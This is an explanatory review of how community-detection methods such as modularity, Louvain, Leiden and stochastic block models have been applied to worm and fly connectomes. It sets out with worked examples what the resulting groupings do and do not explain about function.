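# What connectome modularity has and has not explained about nervous systems

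## Wiring diagrams, graphs and four meanings of explanation

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Neurons are cells that pass signals to one another and to muscles and glands. For about twenty years, researchers have run algorithms on these maps to find groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to neurons outside it. They call a map modular when the share of connections inside groups is well above that expected by chance. Researchers still dispute how much these groups explain about how a nervous system works. Most of the evidence comes from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, because they are among the few animals with a complete connectome.

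A neuron has a cell body and one or more thin branches, which make contact with other neurons at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a substance (a neurotransmitter) that acts on the receiving cell. A good enough image shows which cell is the sender. A gap junction is a channel that lets electrical current pass between two cells. Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, treat gap junctions as two-way links because nobody has demonstrated one-way conduction in the worm and micrographs would not reveal it.

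The textbook neuron, with inputs on one set of branches (dendrites) and outputs on another (the axon), fits mammals better than insects. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which presents the FlyWire map, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) report that most fly neurons have incoming and outgoing synapses on the same branches. A single release site in the fly also usually faces several receiving sites, and FlyWire counts each pair of release and receiving sites as one synapse.

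### From tissue to a list of connections

Making a connectome starts with electron microscopy, because a neuron's finest branches are less than 200 nanometres across and the gap at a synapse is only 10 to 20. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map called BANC, for Brain And Nerve Cord, made by cutting the brain and nerve cord of one female fly into 7,010 sections and imaging each of them. For the male fly, other groups cut the tissue into 66 pieces, scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a very thin layer and scanned again, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026). *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scanning took 13 months on seven microscopes. The journal version, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete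 Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, appeared in *Cell* in September 2026.

Software then aligns the images into a volume and works out which points belong to the same cell, a step called segmentation. FlyWire used neural networks that detect the boundaries between cells. The male map used flood-filling networks. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) explains that these start at a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object. Both methods make mistakes, such as fusing two neurons or cutting a branch off a neuron, and people have to correct them. This proofreading took about 33 person-years for FlyWire, 38.6 for BANC and 44 for the male map.

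Another set of networks finds the synapses. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* describes the method that FlyWire adopted, in which the network predicts whether a point lies on the receiving side of a synapse and, if so, calculates an arrow pointing to the sending side. BANC's detector has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78, so 13% of its detections are false and it misses 22% of the real synapses.

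A larger loss comes when the software assigns synapses to neurons, because many receiving sites sit on tiny twigs that the segmentation has left as loose fragments. In FlyWire, 93.7% of the detected sending sites belong to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving sites do. A wiring diagram can use a synapse only if both ends are assigned to neurons. Berg and colleagues put that share at 40.1% of synapses for the male, and in BANC it is 18%. The synapse counts in all three maps are therefore fairly small samples.

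For this reason analysts usually drop weak connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses in a given direction. *The connectome of an insect brain* (Winding, Pedigo and colleagues, 2023) supports this threshold with a comparison of the left and right halves of one fly larva's brain. More than 80% of connections with at least five synapses had a counterpart on the other side, as did more than 95% of those with at least ten. Weak connections were mostly asymmetrical, whether through reconstruction error or developmental noise. But 66% of all connected pairs in the larva share only one or two synapses. A threshold of five therefore removes most of the connections while keeping just over half of the synapses, so any grouping an algorithm then finds depends on the threshold chosen beforehand.

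The main maps are these:

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, adult hermaphrodite | 302 | 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions in the 2011 wiring | Varshney and colleagues |
| Fly larva, brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Winding and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire, 2024) | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Dorkenwald and colleagues |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord (BANC, June 2026) | 155,916 of about 160,000 expected | order of 100 million in the animal; 18% of those detected have both cells identified | *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* |
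| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord (September 2026) | 166,691 | about 125 million with both ends on proofread neurons | Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain |

The worm's synapse totals come from *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which uses the 2011 wiring, and they are less settled than they look. The worm map combines data from several animals, and the 2011 version fills in part of the hermaphrodite's midbody from a male. Cook, Jarrell and colleagues (2019), in *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*, re-analysed the original images and added new ones. *Communities in C. elegans connectome through the prism of non-backtracking walks* reports 6,334 connections in their version and 2,990 in an older one, for the same 302 neurons. Two studies of the worm connectome may therefore have clustered quite different graphs.

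### A connectome as a matrix

Researchers analyse a connectome as a wiring graph, in which each neuron is a node and each connection is an edge with a direction and a weight, normally the number of synapses. A matrix holds the same information. In an example with four imaginary neurons, A is a sensory neuron, D drives a muscle, and B and C lie between them. Each entry in the matrix counts the chemical synapses from the row's neuron to the column's neuron.

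| from / to | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If B and C also share three gap junctions, these go into a second matrix, with a 3 in row B, column C and another in row C, column B. The second matrix is symmetric, unlike the first. A threshold of five synapses would delete the 2.

Two routes now lead from A to D. Multiplying the counts along each route and adding the products gives a crude estimate of how strongly A could drive D: 12 × 9 = 108 through B plus 7 × 8 = 56 through C, or 164. The estimate depends on several things that the matrix does not contain.

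The first is sign, which is whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell. If C is inhibitory, the total falls from 164 to 108 − 56 = 52. Varshney and colleagues could not determine the sign of a synapse from micrographs of the worm, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that direct electrical evidence is still lacking. Modellers therefore commonly assume that the worm's 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA inhibit and that the rest do not. For the fly, software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. Dorkenwald and colleagues then treat acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. They assign one transmitter to each neuron, although they acknowledge that some fly neurons release more than one.

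Synapses also differ in strength. The worm matrices give every contact equal weight whatever its size, and *A weighted network analysis framework for the hourglass effect* uses plain counts because it is unclear how size affects transmission. In the fly, the conductance of an inhibitory synapse can be ten times that of an excitatory one. If that factor is applied to the synapses from C to D, the sum becomes 108 − 560 = −452, so A now silences D even though the matrix has not changed.

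The wiring diagram also leaves out timing. If the signal through B reaches D first, D may fire briefly before C shuts it off. If C's signal arrives first, D may not fire at all. Dorkenwald and colleagues rank neurons by how "early" sensory signals would reach them through the wiring, but warn against reading the ranks as real delays.

Some cells also signal without synapses, by releasing hormones or neuropeptides (small protein-like messengers) that act at a distance. BANC identifies many endocrine cells and matches some of them with the peptides they release and the organs they act on, but a matrix of synapses cannot represent these effects. The FlyWire matrix also lacks gap junctions, because the images are too coarse to show them.

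Even the choice of nodes is open to question. One fly neuron, CT1, has 6,399 receiving partners, and some large neurons have compartments that work somewhat independently of each other. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that these compartments, rather than whole cells, should perhaps be the nodes. CT1, now the most connected node in the brain, would then be split into many nodes with ordinary numbers of connections.

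### Communities and functional modules

A community is a group of nodes that an algorithm picks out by their pattern of connections. *Functions of C. elegans Neurons from Synaptic Connectivity*, for example, adds the worm's chemical and gap-junction matrices, applies a community-detection method and obtains ten communities. Calling a group a community implies nothing about what its neurons do. A functional module is a set of neurons that experiments have shown to do a distinguishable job, for instance because destroying or silencing them makes one behaviour fail but leaves others intact.

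The worm's AVA and AVB neurons show why the two need separate names. The AVA pair coordinates backward movement and the AVB pair forward movement, and both pairs have unusually many gap-junction partners. An algorithm might put them in one community or in two. Either grouping would correctly describe the wiring under that algorithm's criterion but would not establish that the pairs command opposite movements.

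Researchers can also group neurons by criteria other than dense connections. Winding and colleagues sorted the larva's neurons by the similarity of their connections to other neurons, so cells with the same kinds of partners fall together even if they barely connect with each other. By that standard, B and C above belong together, since both receive from A and send to D. Researchers use these terms loosely, and the "modules" in a paper may be communities, sets of similar cells or groups with a demonstrated job.

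### What it can mean to explain

Varshney and colleagues wrote that knowledge of the wiring "may not be sufficient to understand the function of nervous systems", though it is likely necessary. Whether it is sufficient depends on what one wants to explain, and saying that a connectome's structure "explains" something can mean at least four things.

In the weakest sense of explanation, a description summarises the wiring. FlyWire contains 2.7 million connections of five or more synapses. Dorkenwald and colleagues reduce them to a table of projections between 78 brain regions, whose 6,084 entries a person can inspect. A division into communities can also summarise the wiring. It succeeds if it is compact, loses little information and describes a second animal about as well as the first. It can meet all these criteria without explaining the function of any individual neuron.

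More ambitiously, a description may predict a neuron's role. Berg and colleagues grouped the neurons that run through the male fly's neck by their routes from senses to muscles. Simple rules then recovered the behaviours that earlier work had assigned to some of these neurons. This is encouraging, but the rules were written with the known cases in mind. A harder test is to use the grouping to predict the role of an unstudied neuron before anyone does the experiment. In the same paper, they propose that two unstudied neurons with shared inputs work against each other, a prediction that would provide such a test but has not yet been checked by experiment.

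A third meaning is predicting neural activity, such as which neurons fire when a fly tastes sugar, or the effects of an intervention, such as destroying a cell with a laser. Predicting the effects of an intervention is more demanding, since two neurons can be active together merely because a third drives both. The missing signs and strengths start to matter here. The BANC paper reports some 24 billion "influence" scores, each an estimate of how strongly one neuron could affect another, but the scores have no sign and the paper calls them "no substitute for experiments".

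The strongest claim is to give the mechanism of a behaviour: which parts are involved, what each one does, and how they produce the behaviour together. FlyWire offers a small candidate in the circuit of the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of the fly's head. Some downstream neurons receive closely matched amounts of inhibition from the ocellus on their own side and excitation from the one on the opposite side, so a difference in light between the two sides should activate them. Dorkenwald and colleagues infer that the circuit rolls the head and body to turn the ocelli towards light. This is still a hypothesis, but it is clear what would refute it. They reached it by tracing named cells from sensor to output and using the predicted sign of each connection, without relying on communities.

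An explanation can succeed in one of these senses without succeeding in the others. A division of the wiring can summarize the connections very well but still predict activity poorly, and a mechanism can be correct even if its neurons are spread over several communities.

AI researchers have a practical reason to follow this work. A trained artificial neural network is also a set of units with weighted connections, and some researchers cluster those weights, hoping to find parts that do separate jobs and can be inspected one at a time. Neuroscientists also infer parts from connections and function from parts, but they study systems that nobody designed and can test the results on living animals. Their record gives AI researchers some idea of how far clustering alone is likely to get them. That is the reason to look, more than the resemblance Winding and colleagues point out between some features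 of the larval brain, such as its nested loops, and current deep-learning designs.

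## How communities are found in a wiring graph and how the methods mislead

Most researchers divide a connectome into communities either by searching for the division with the highest score, usually modularity, or by fitting a statistical model to the graph, usually the stochastic block model. The two methods define a group differently, so they can find different communities in the same animal's wiring.

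### Modularity

Modularity, written Q, is the share of edges inside groups minus the share that a null model puts there. A null model is a randomised graph that keeps chosen features of the real one and serves as a baseline. The usual null model keeps each node's degree (its number of connections) and otherwise joins nodes at random. For an undirected graph with m edges,

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (K_c/2m)²]

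where the sum runs over the groups, L_c is the number of edges inside group c, and K_c is the summed degree of its nodes. Each edge has two ends, so the graph has 2m ends and group c holds K_c of them. If the ends pair up at random, an edge has both ends in c with a probability of about (K_c/2m)².

Suppose nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge joins nodes 3 and 4. The graph has seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them, and its nodes' degrees sum to 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so treating the triangles as two groups gives Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.357. Putting all six nodes in one group gives Q = 0, and keeping two groups but moving node 3 in with nodes 4, 5 and 6 gives Q ≈ 0.122.

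Connectomes have directed, weighted edges, and the formula becomes

Q = (1/m) Σ_ij [A_ij − s_i^out s_j^in/m]

where the sum covers only pairs of neurons in the same group. Here m is the total number of synapses, A_ij is the number from neuron i to neuron j, s_i^out is the number that i sends, and s_j^in is the number that j receives.

### The Louvain and Leiden algorithms

Even a small connectome can be divided in far too many ways to try them all. Maximising Q is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009, *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*). Researchers therefore use shortcuts, and Louvain is one of the most popular.

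*Stochastic Blockmodeling of the Modules and Core of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome* (Pavlovic, Vértes and colleagues, 2014) describes the Louvain algorithm, which starts with every node in its own group. The algorithm takes the nodes one at a time, calculates how much modularity (Q) would rise if the node joined each neighbour's group, and makes the move with the largest gain. When no single move raises Q, it collapses each group into one node and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

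Adding node i to group c changes Q by e/m − k_iK_c/(2m²), where e is the number of edges between them, k_i is the node's degree and K_c is the total degree of the nodes in the group. In the two-triangle graph, putting node 1 with node 2 would raise Q by 1/7 − (2 × 2)/98 = 0.102, and putting it with node 3 would raise Q by 0.082, so it joins node 2. Adding node 3 to that pair raises Q by 0.163, against 0.051 for putting it with node 4. Node 4 then joins node 5, because joining the first triangle would lower Q. Node 5 moves to node 6, because node 6's lower degree makes the gain slightly larger, and in the next round node 4 joins them. Louvain then collapses each triangle into one node. Merging the two would lower Q by 0.357, so the algorithm stops.

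On larger graphs, the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the nodes. Pavlovic and colleagues ran it from many random starts and kept the division with the highest Q.

Louvain can also return a community whose parts are not connected to each other. This can happen when a node that holds two parts of a group together moves to another group and the parts keep the same label. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found that up to 25% of Louvain's communities were badly connected and up to 16% were disconnected. Before the collapse, their Leiden algorithm breaks each group into well-connected parts, then collapses those parts instead of the whole group. They prove that every community it returns is connected. Leiden improves the search, but if the score is still Q, the faults of Q remain.

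### Stochastic block models

A stochastic block model assigns each neuron to a block and assumes that the chance of a connection between two neurons depends only on their blocks. A directed graph with three blocks has nine probabilities, one for each ordered pair of blocks. Connections need not be most likely within a block, so a block can group neurons by shared partners, like the larval groups described earlier.

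Pavlovic and colleagues fitted a simple stochastic block model to the C. elegans connectome, with undirected edges that were either present or absent. The fit estimates the block sizes, the connection probabilities and which block each neuron belongs to. The probabilities form a small table, which researchers can use to generate artificial connectomes and check how closely they resemble the real one.

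A plain block model tends to sort neurons by how many connections they have, because neurons in the same block share the same connection probabilities, and a neuron with 90 connections can hardly share them with one that has five. The degree-corrected variant gives each neuron its own propensity to connect, θ. The expected number of edges between neuron i in block r and neuron j in block s is θ_iθ_jω_rs, where ω_rs is the strength of the link between the blocks. This correction helps find circuits regardless of their hubs, but it can hide a core of highly connected neurons that the plain model would set apart. A nested block model treats the blocks as nodes of a smaller graph, fits another block model to that graph and repeats the process, producing groups within groups.

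The number of blocks needs a penalty, because extra blocks never make the best fit worse. A common rule is to minimise the description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the model plus those needed to state the graph given the model. In a very simple code, the two triangles take 16.7 bits as a single block: 4 to give the number of edges and 12.7 to specify which seven of the 15 possible pairs they join. As two blocks they take 16.5 bits: 6 to assign the nodes, 7.3 to give the number of edges inside and between the blocks, and 3.2 to locate the bridge among nine possible pairs.

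The saving is so small that it barely justifies splitting the six nodes into two groups, even though Q is 0.357. The split is much better justified for two fully connected groups of five nodes joined by one edge, which take about 47 bits to describe as one block and 26 as two. Pavlovic and colleagues used a related rule, the integrated classification likelihood, which also weighs a model's fit against its complexity.

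### Why the two approaches can disagree

The four-neuron matrix given earlier shows how the results can differ. In it, A sends to B and C, both of which send to D, and C has a weak link to B. The directed, weighted Q for some of the possible divisions is:

| Division | Q |
|---|---|
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 0.089 |
| {A, C} and {B, D} | 0.087 |
| All four together | 0 |
| {A}, {B, C} and {D} | −0.224 |

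Q is highest when each middle neuron is grouped with the neurons at one end of the circuit. Dividing the circuit into sensory, middle and motor layers gives a Q far below zero, because almost all the synapses run between layers.

A block model with three blocks gives exactly those layers. Of the six ways to sort four neurons into three blocks, this one leaves the least unexplained. Given the number of connections within and between the blocks, only the direction of the link between B and C is undetermined. A method that penalizes extra blocks would not choose three for only four neurons, but it could for a circuit with many cells in each layer.

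The layers would suit someone looking for stages of processing, and the pairs would suit someone looking for tightly linked cells. The choice of method partly determines which groups are found. For one version of the worm graph, Pavlovic and colleagues found four or five communities by maximising Q and nine blocks with the block model.

### The resolution limit

Maximising Q can also merge groups that any observer would keep apart. Suppose that e_ab edges link groups a and b. A merger puts these edges inside a group, which adds e_ab/m to Q. It also replaces K_a² + K_b² in the penalty with (K_a + K_b)², which subtracts K_aK_b/2m². The merger therefore raises Q whenever

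e_ab > K_aK_b/2m

The right-hand side is the number of edges that the null model predicts between the two groups. It shrinks as the rest of the graph grows, even if nothing changes in a or b, and in a large enough graph it falls below one. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2007), illustrated this with a ring of 30 groups of five nodes, each group fully connected inside and linked to the next by one edge. The obvious division into 30 groups has a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into pairs raises it to 0.888.

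According to *Community detection in graphs* (2009), two equal groups joined by a single edge merge if each has a summed degree below about √(2m), where m is the number of edges in the whole graph. For m = 3,250, which is within the range of published worm graphs, this threshold is √6,500 ≈ 80.6.

The worm's 302 neurons have 3,250 edges between them, for an average degree of 21.5, so a summed degree of 80 amounts to fewer than four neurons of average degree. Few groups that small in the worm are connected by only a single edge. But with ten edges between two groups, the limit rises to 254, or about twelve neurons each, and a real circuit of that size could go undetected. In FlyWire, with 2.7 million connections, even the single-edge limit is a summed degree of about 2,300, or 60 neurons of average degree.

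Fortunato and Barthélemy also tested real networks. For their worm graph, the highest Q they found was 0.402, with four communities. When they maximised Q again inside each community, the four split into fifteen. Each of the fifteen had more internal edges than the null model predicts, although Q for the finer division was lower, at 0.361. They recommend checking inside every community like this, but warn that the procedure ignores the links between the original communities.

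Another common remedy is to multiply the null term by a resolution parameter, γ, so that groups merge only if e_ab > γK_aK_b/2m. A higher γ keeps small groups apart but also breaks up large ones. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that when group sizes vary widely, every value of γ either merges small groups or splits large ones, even in graphs where other methods find the groups easily.

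The constant Potts model scores groups differently, by comparing the density of edges between two groups with a fixed density γ. It favours merging them if e_ab > γn_an_b, where e_ab is the number of edges between the groups and n_a and n_b are their numbers of nodes. The size of the rest of the graph no longer affects the decision, and *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) cites a proof that this score is free of the resolution limit under one formal definition. The researcher still has to choose γ, and the connectome does not determine a correct value. Block models are not guaranteed to avoid the limit, since Good and colleagues note that several likelihood-based methods have resolution limits too.

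### High scores without real groups

Random graphs can easily have a Q above 0.3 to 0.4, which Fortunato and Barthélemy wrote usually indicates real communities. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives an approximate formula for the maximum Q of graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. For 200 nodes and a 2% chance, the formula gives 0.54.

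The search itself produces the groups. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division will have unusually many edges within its groups by chance. In this example, the best division has about seven groups with 36 internal edges each, whereas a random division would have about eight per group.

The remedy is to run the same search on randomised graphs and report how far the real Q exceeds theirs. Fortunato and Barthélemy's worm graph, with 306 nodes and 2,345 edges, has a Q of 0.40, while the formula gives about 0.23 for a random graph with the same numbers of nodes and edges. The worm graph is therefore more modular than expected from those numbers alone. A fairer comparison also keeps the spread of degrees, and *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* derives the expected Q for that case.

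Q values from different animals are hard to compare for a similar reason. Good and colleagues show that the highest possible Q tends towards 1 as a graph gains modules, and they cite a web graph of 118 million nodes with a Q of at least 0.984. If a fly connectome has a higher Q than a worm's, the difference may be due entirely to the fly connectome's larger size.

A network can also score high on modularity just because its nodes connect mainly to near neighbours. A ring of 200 nodes, each connected only to its two neighbours, has no groups, but cutting it into about 14 arcs leaves nearly all the edges inside an arc. Guimerà and colleagues' formula gives a Q of 0.86 for this ring.

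Neurons also tend to connect with cells close to them, but the standard null model allows connections between any two neurons regardless of distance. A high Q may therefore reflect only that axons are short. Finding groups that distance alone doesn't explain requires a null model that reproduces how connections become less common with distance, as some models of cortex do.

### Many nearly equal answers

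Even when Q is well above its baseline, many different divisions may have almost the same score. Good and colleagues consider a graph with k sparsely linked groups of similar size. Merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.005 for 20 groups. There are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine the groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups, and many of these divisions score nearly as well as the best. Singling out one division becomes harder as the network becomes more modular.

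Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions of the same network can disagree even about the largest groups, which a biologist would interpret first. They took many high-scoring divisions of the metabolic network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, which has 482 nodes, and merged everything outside the nine largest groups of each into a single group. The average disagreement between the divisions fell by only 0.05%, so the smaller groups accounted for almost none of it.

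Researchers can reduce the problem by running the algorithm many times, recording how often each pair of neurons is assigned to the same community, and trusting only the groups that recur. A single published division with the highest Q doesn't show how many other divisions scored nearly as high.

Two methods can also agree because they do nearly the same calculation, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Rubinov (2025), in *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience*, shows that a normalised form of modularity, after a correction for degree, has the same objective as k-means, a standard method for clustering data points. Rubinov tested this on human brain-imaging data, not on wiring between single neurons.

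### Thresholds and lost direction

Removing weak connections below a threshold can also change how much the best division's Q exceeds the second-best. In the four-neuron example, a threshold of five synapses deletes the two synapses from C to B. The best Q rises from 0.089 to 0.148 and the second-best is 0.097, so the top two scores, which were nearly equal, are now clearly different, although the circuit is the same. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds shows which groups depend on the threshold.

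Many studies also ignore the direction of connections and treat each one as two-way. Even the directed version of Q hardly uses direction, as Cionca, Chan and Van De Ville (2025) point out in *Community detection for directed networks revisited using bimodularity*. If neurons i and j are in the same group, Q adds the connections from i to j to those from j to i, so only their total matters. Reversing a connection changes Q only by changing how many connections each neuron sends and receives.

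Their alternative, bimodularity, pairs each sending community with a receiving community. It measures the share of connections that run from senders to their own receivers, minus the share that the null model predicts. In the four-neuron graph, pairing sender {A} with receivers {B, C}, and senders {B, C} with receiver {D}, covers 36 of the 38 synapses. The null model predicts half, so bimodularity is 0.447. The score detects the flow through the layers, which ordinary Q penalises.

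To find such communities, Cionca and colleagues factorise the matrix of differences between actual and expected connections. This gives every neuron one set of coordinates as a sender and another as a receiver. They then cluster the edges, using the sender coordinates of the neuron where each edge starts and the receiver coordinates of the neuron where it ends. One neuron can therefore belong to several communities and play a different role in each.

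They applied this method to 279 worm neurons with 2,194 chemical connections, 89% of which run only one way. The strongest pattern separated the circuits for head and body movement. One community ran from sensory neurons in the body to AVA, AVB and AVD, interneurons (cells between sensory and motor neurons) in the head. Another ran from these interneurons to motor neurons in the body.

This agrees with what biologists already knew about how the worm moves, and it is more informative than a list of densely linked cells. But Cionca and colleagues used that knowledge to interpret the communities, so the agreement is a weak test. They also had to choose the number of communities, and they acknowledge that bimodularity has the same resolution limit as Q.

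### Checking communities against labels

Researchers often compare communities with labels that biologists assigned beforehand, such as a neuron's type or position. A common measure is the adjusted Rand index. It goes through every pair of neurons and counts the pair as consistent if both groupings put the two neurons together or both keep them apart. If R is the share of consistent pairs and E is the share expected by chance for groups of the same sizes, then

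adjusted Rand index = (R − E)/(1 − E)

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, and it can fall slightly below 0. In a small network, a few differences can lower it a lot. Suppose the labels for the two triangles place node 3 with nodes 4, 5 and 6. The labels and the triangles then agree on 10 of the 15 pairs of nodes, compared with 7.6 expected by chance, so the index is 0.32, although only one node of six is out of place.

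A low score may not mean that the algorithm has failed, because the labels may describe something other than the pattern it is designed to find. For example, a reflex circuit contains sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons, so an algorithm that recovered every reflex circuit perfectly would score badly against labels for those three cell types. It is safer to compare communities with several sets of labels, chosen before anyone sees the result.

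*Exact Recovery by Neighborhood Smoothing in Directed Stochastic Block Models* (Aalipur and Qin, 2026) used these three labels to test a method that keeps the direction of connections. For each neuron, the method finds others with similar outgoing connections and averages those connections to estimate how likely the neuron is to send a connection to each other cell. It then clusters the neurons by these estimates. On 280 worm neurons with 2,846 directed chemical connections, and with the number of groups fixed at three, the method's adjusted Rand index was 0.246. The three comparison methods scored 0.176, 0.170 and 0.052.

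The improvement is real, but agreement with the labels is still modest. With the best matching of groups to labels, the method matched the labels of 167 neurons, whereas calling every neuron "motor" would match 116. Sixty-six neurons, 64 of them motor neurons, have no outgoing connections in this graph, so a method based on outgoing connections cannot tell them apart. Aalipur and Qin treat the labels as an outside benchmark, without claiming that they are the true groups.

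Their method also has no general advantage. In one set of simulated graphs with 2,000 nodes, it did best when each node had about 220 outgoing connections, but two methods based on matrix factorisation did better when each node had about 55.

Aalipur and Qin also deleted worm connections at random and repeated the analysis. With half the connections left, the index fell to 0.141, still slightly better than the other methods' results. The synapses missing from the fly maps, many on loose twigs, are less evenly spread than these random deletions.

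## Communities in the wiring of the worm C. elegans

The worm is a good animal for checking communities against function because biologists can identify each of its neurons and kill one with a laser to see what the animal can no longer do. Four analyses published between 2010 and 2024 divide its wiring into four to ten communities, and all of them link the communities to behaviour.

### Four analyses

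In *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System*, Pan, Chatterjee and Sinha (2010) analyzed 279 neurons, leaving out the 20 neurons of the pharynx (the muscular tube the worm feeds with) and three neurons with no known connections. Their spectral method splits the graph in two, using the leading eigenvector of a matrix of actual minus expected connections, and keeps splitting the parts as long as doing so raises Q. They found six communities this way.

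Sohn, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Cluster Analysis Reveals the Systemic Organization of the Caenorhabditis elegans Connectome*, clustered the same 279 neurons but used biology to choose among the many divisions with nearly equal scores. Most of the worm's neurons come in left-right pairs with similar functions, and two standard algorithms had separated eight or nine of the 93 pairs. Sohn and colleagues therefore allowed only divisions that kept every pair together. They searched for the best one by simulated annealing, a random search that accepts some changes that lower the score, but fewer as it proceeds. The best division from more than 10,000 runs had five communities, and the other high-scoring divisions were similar.

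Pavlovic and colleagues used the same neurons with unweighted, undirected connections. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) used the newer map by Cook and colleagues and included the muscles and the pharynx. It weighted each connection by the size of its synapses, measured as the number of microscope sections they span.

| Study | Graph | Method | Communities | Q | Compared with |
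|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 279 neurons, weighted and directed | Spectral | 6 | 0.491 | Ganglia, cell lineage, seven known circuits |
| Sohn and colleagues | 279 neurons, weighted and directed | Simulated annealing, pairs kept together | 5 | 0.490 | Touch and chemical-sensing circuits |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | 279 neurons, unweighted and undirected | Block model / Louvain / spectral | 9 / 5 / 4 | – / 0.411 / 0.402 | Ganglia, neuron types and classes, locomotion circuit |
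| Emmons | 473 nodes, including muscles and pharynx | Spectral | 10 | 0.517 | Broad categories of behaviour |

### Why the counts differ

Much of the variation comes from the choice of connections. Pan and colleagues ran one algorithm on the same neurons with different kinds of connection. Chemical synapses alone gave two communities when every connection counted equally and four when connections were weighted by number. Gap junctions alone gave 11 and 15, respectively, and the two kinds together gave three and six.

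We can probably learn little about the worm from the high community counts for gap junctions. When Pan and colleagues shuffled the weighted gap-junction graph while keeping each neuron's number of connections, the shuffled versions still split into 12.5 communities on average. Shuffled versions of the combined graph split into about five, give or take 1.5, so even the real graph's six is unremarkable. But the real combined graph's modularity score, Q, was 0.491, well above the shuffled average of 0.258. The evidence that the worm's wiring is modular is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of modules.

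The extra communities in Emmons's division come partly from cells that the other studies omitted. One of his ten is the pharynx, and three more separate small groups of muscles for egg laying and defecation. That leaves six, the same number that Pan and colleagues found, although they may not contain the same cells.

Emmons warns that the exact boundaries between communities "may be quite arbitrary". His algorithm put the left and right AIM neurons in different communities, which the rule used by Sohn and colleagues would have forbidden. It also separated two SIA neurons from the rest of their class, and he doubts that this reflects any difference in function.

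### Groups that recur

The pharynx is the clearest community. Emmons's algorithm put all the pharyngeal neurons and muscles in one group, which connects to the rest of the nervous system through a pair of neurons called RIP. The other three studies excluded the pharynx, so they cannot confirm this result. The result was also expected, because biologists already treated the pharynx as a separate system.

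Other groups of neurons recur across studies. Neurons in the head that sense chemicals and temperature are mostly in the same community in the analyses by Sohn and colleagues, Pavlovic and colleagues, and Emmons. In two of these analyses, that community also contains the interneurons AIA, AIY and AIZ, which receive connections from many of these sensory neurons. Motor neurons along the belly dominate at least one community in every study. Neurons that move the head or sense touch at the nose also tend to group together.

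The studies that agree are not fully independent. Pan, Sohn, Pavlovic and their colleagues all used the same revised wiring data, and the map by Cook and colleagues draws on many of the same images. Different methods found the recurring groups, but these studies do not show that the groups would recur in another worm. Some groups were also visible without an algorithm. Emmons notes that White and colleagues, who published the original wiring diagram in 1986, had already pointed out groups roughly like three of his.

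The studies' results differ most clearly on the command interneurons, which control forward and backward movement. When Pavlovic and colleagues analysed the network, both modularity methods grouped most of these neurons with the motor neurons they drive. The block model instead put the AVA, AVB and PVC pairs in their own block, whose neurons averaged about 74 connections, and put AVD and AVE in another small block with DVA and PVR. These two blocks correspond closely to the worm's rich club, a set of highly connected neurons that are more connected to each other than a null model predicts.

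Pavlovic and colleagues consider the nine-block division more faithful to the biology. It was also more stable, coming up repeatedly from different random starts, whereas Louvain's best division came up only once. But none of their three methods produced a division with an adjusted Rand index above 0.26 when compared with the worm's ganglia (clusters of cell bodies), neuron types or neuron classes.

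### Whether saving wire explains the modules

Modules might arise simply because long nerve fibres take more resources to build and maintain, which favours short connections. Pan and colleagues argue that this only partly explains them. Their communities differed in average position along the body, but seven of the 15 pairs of communities showed no significant separation. Using the ganglia as communities gave a Q of only 0.203, against 0.491 for the best division. Shared ancestry between cells did not account for the communities either.

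They then asked whether the wiring was a good compromise between short fibres and short routes for signals. They shuffled which neurons were connected, keeping each neuron's position and number of connections the same. They compared the networks on wiring cost, the total distance between the cell bodies of connected neurons, and efficiency, which is higher when signals can pass between neurons in fewer steps. The real worm's network had a higher wiring cost than shuffled networks with the same efficiency.

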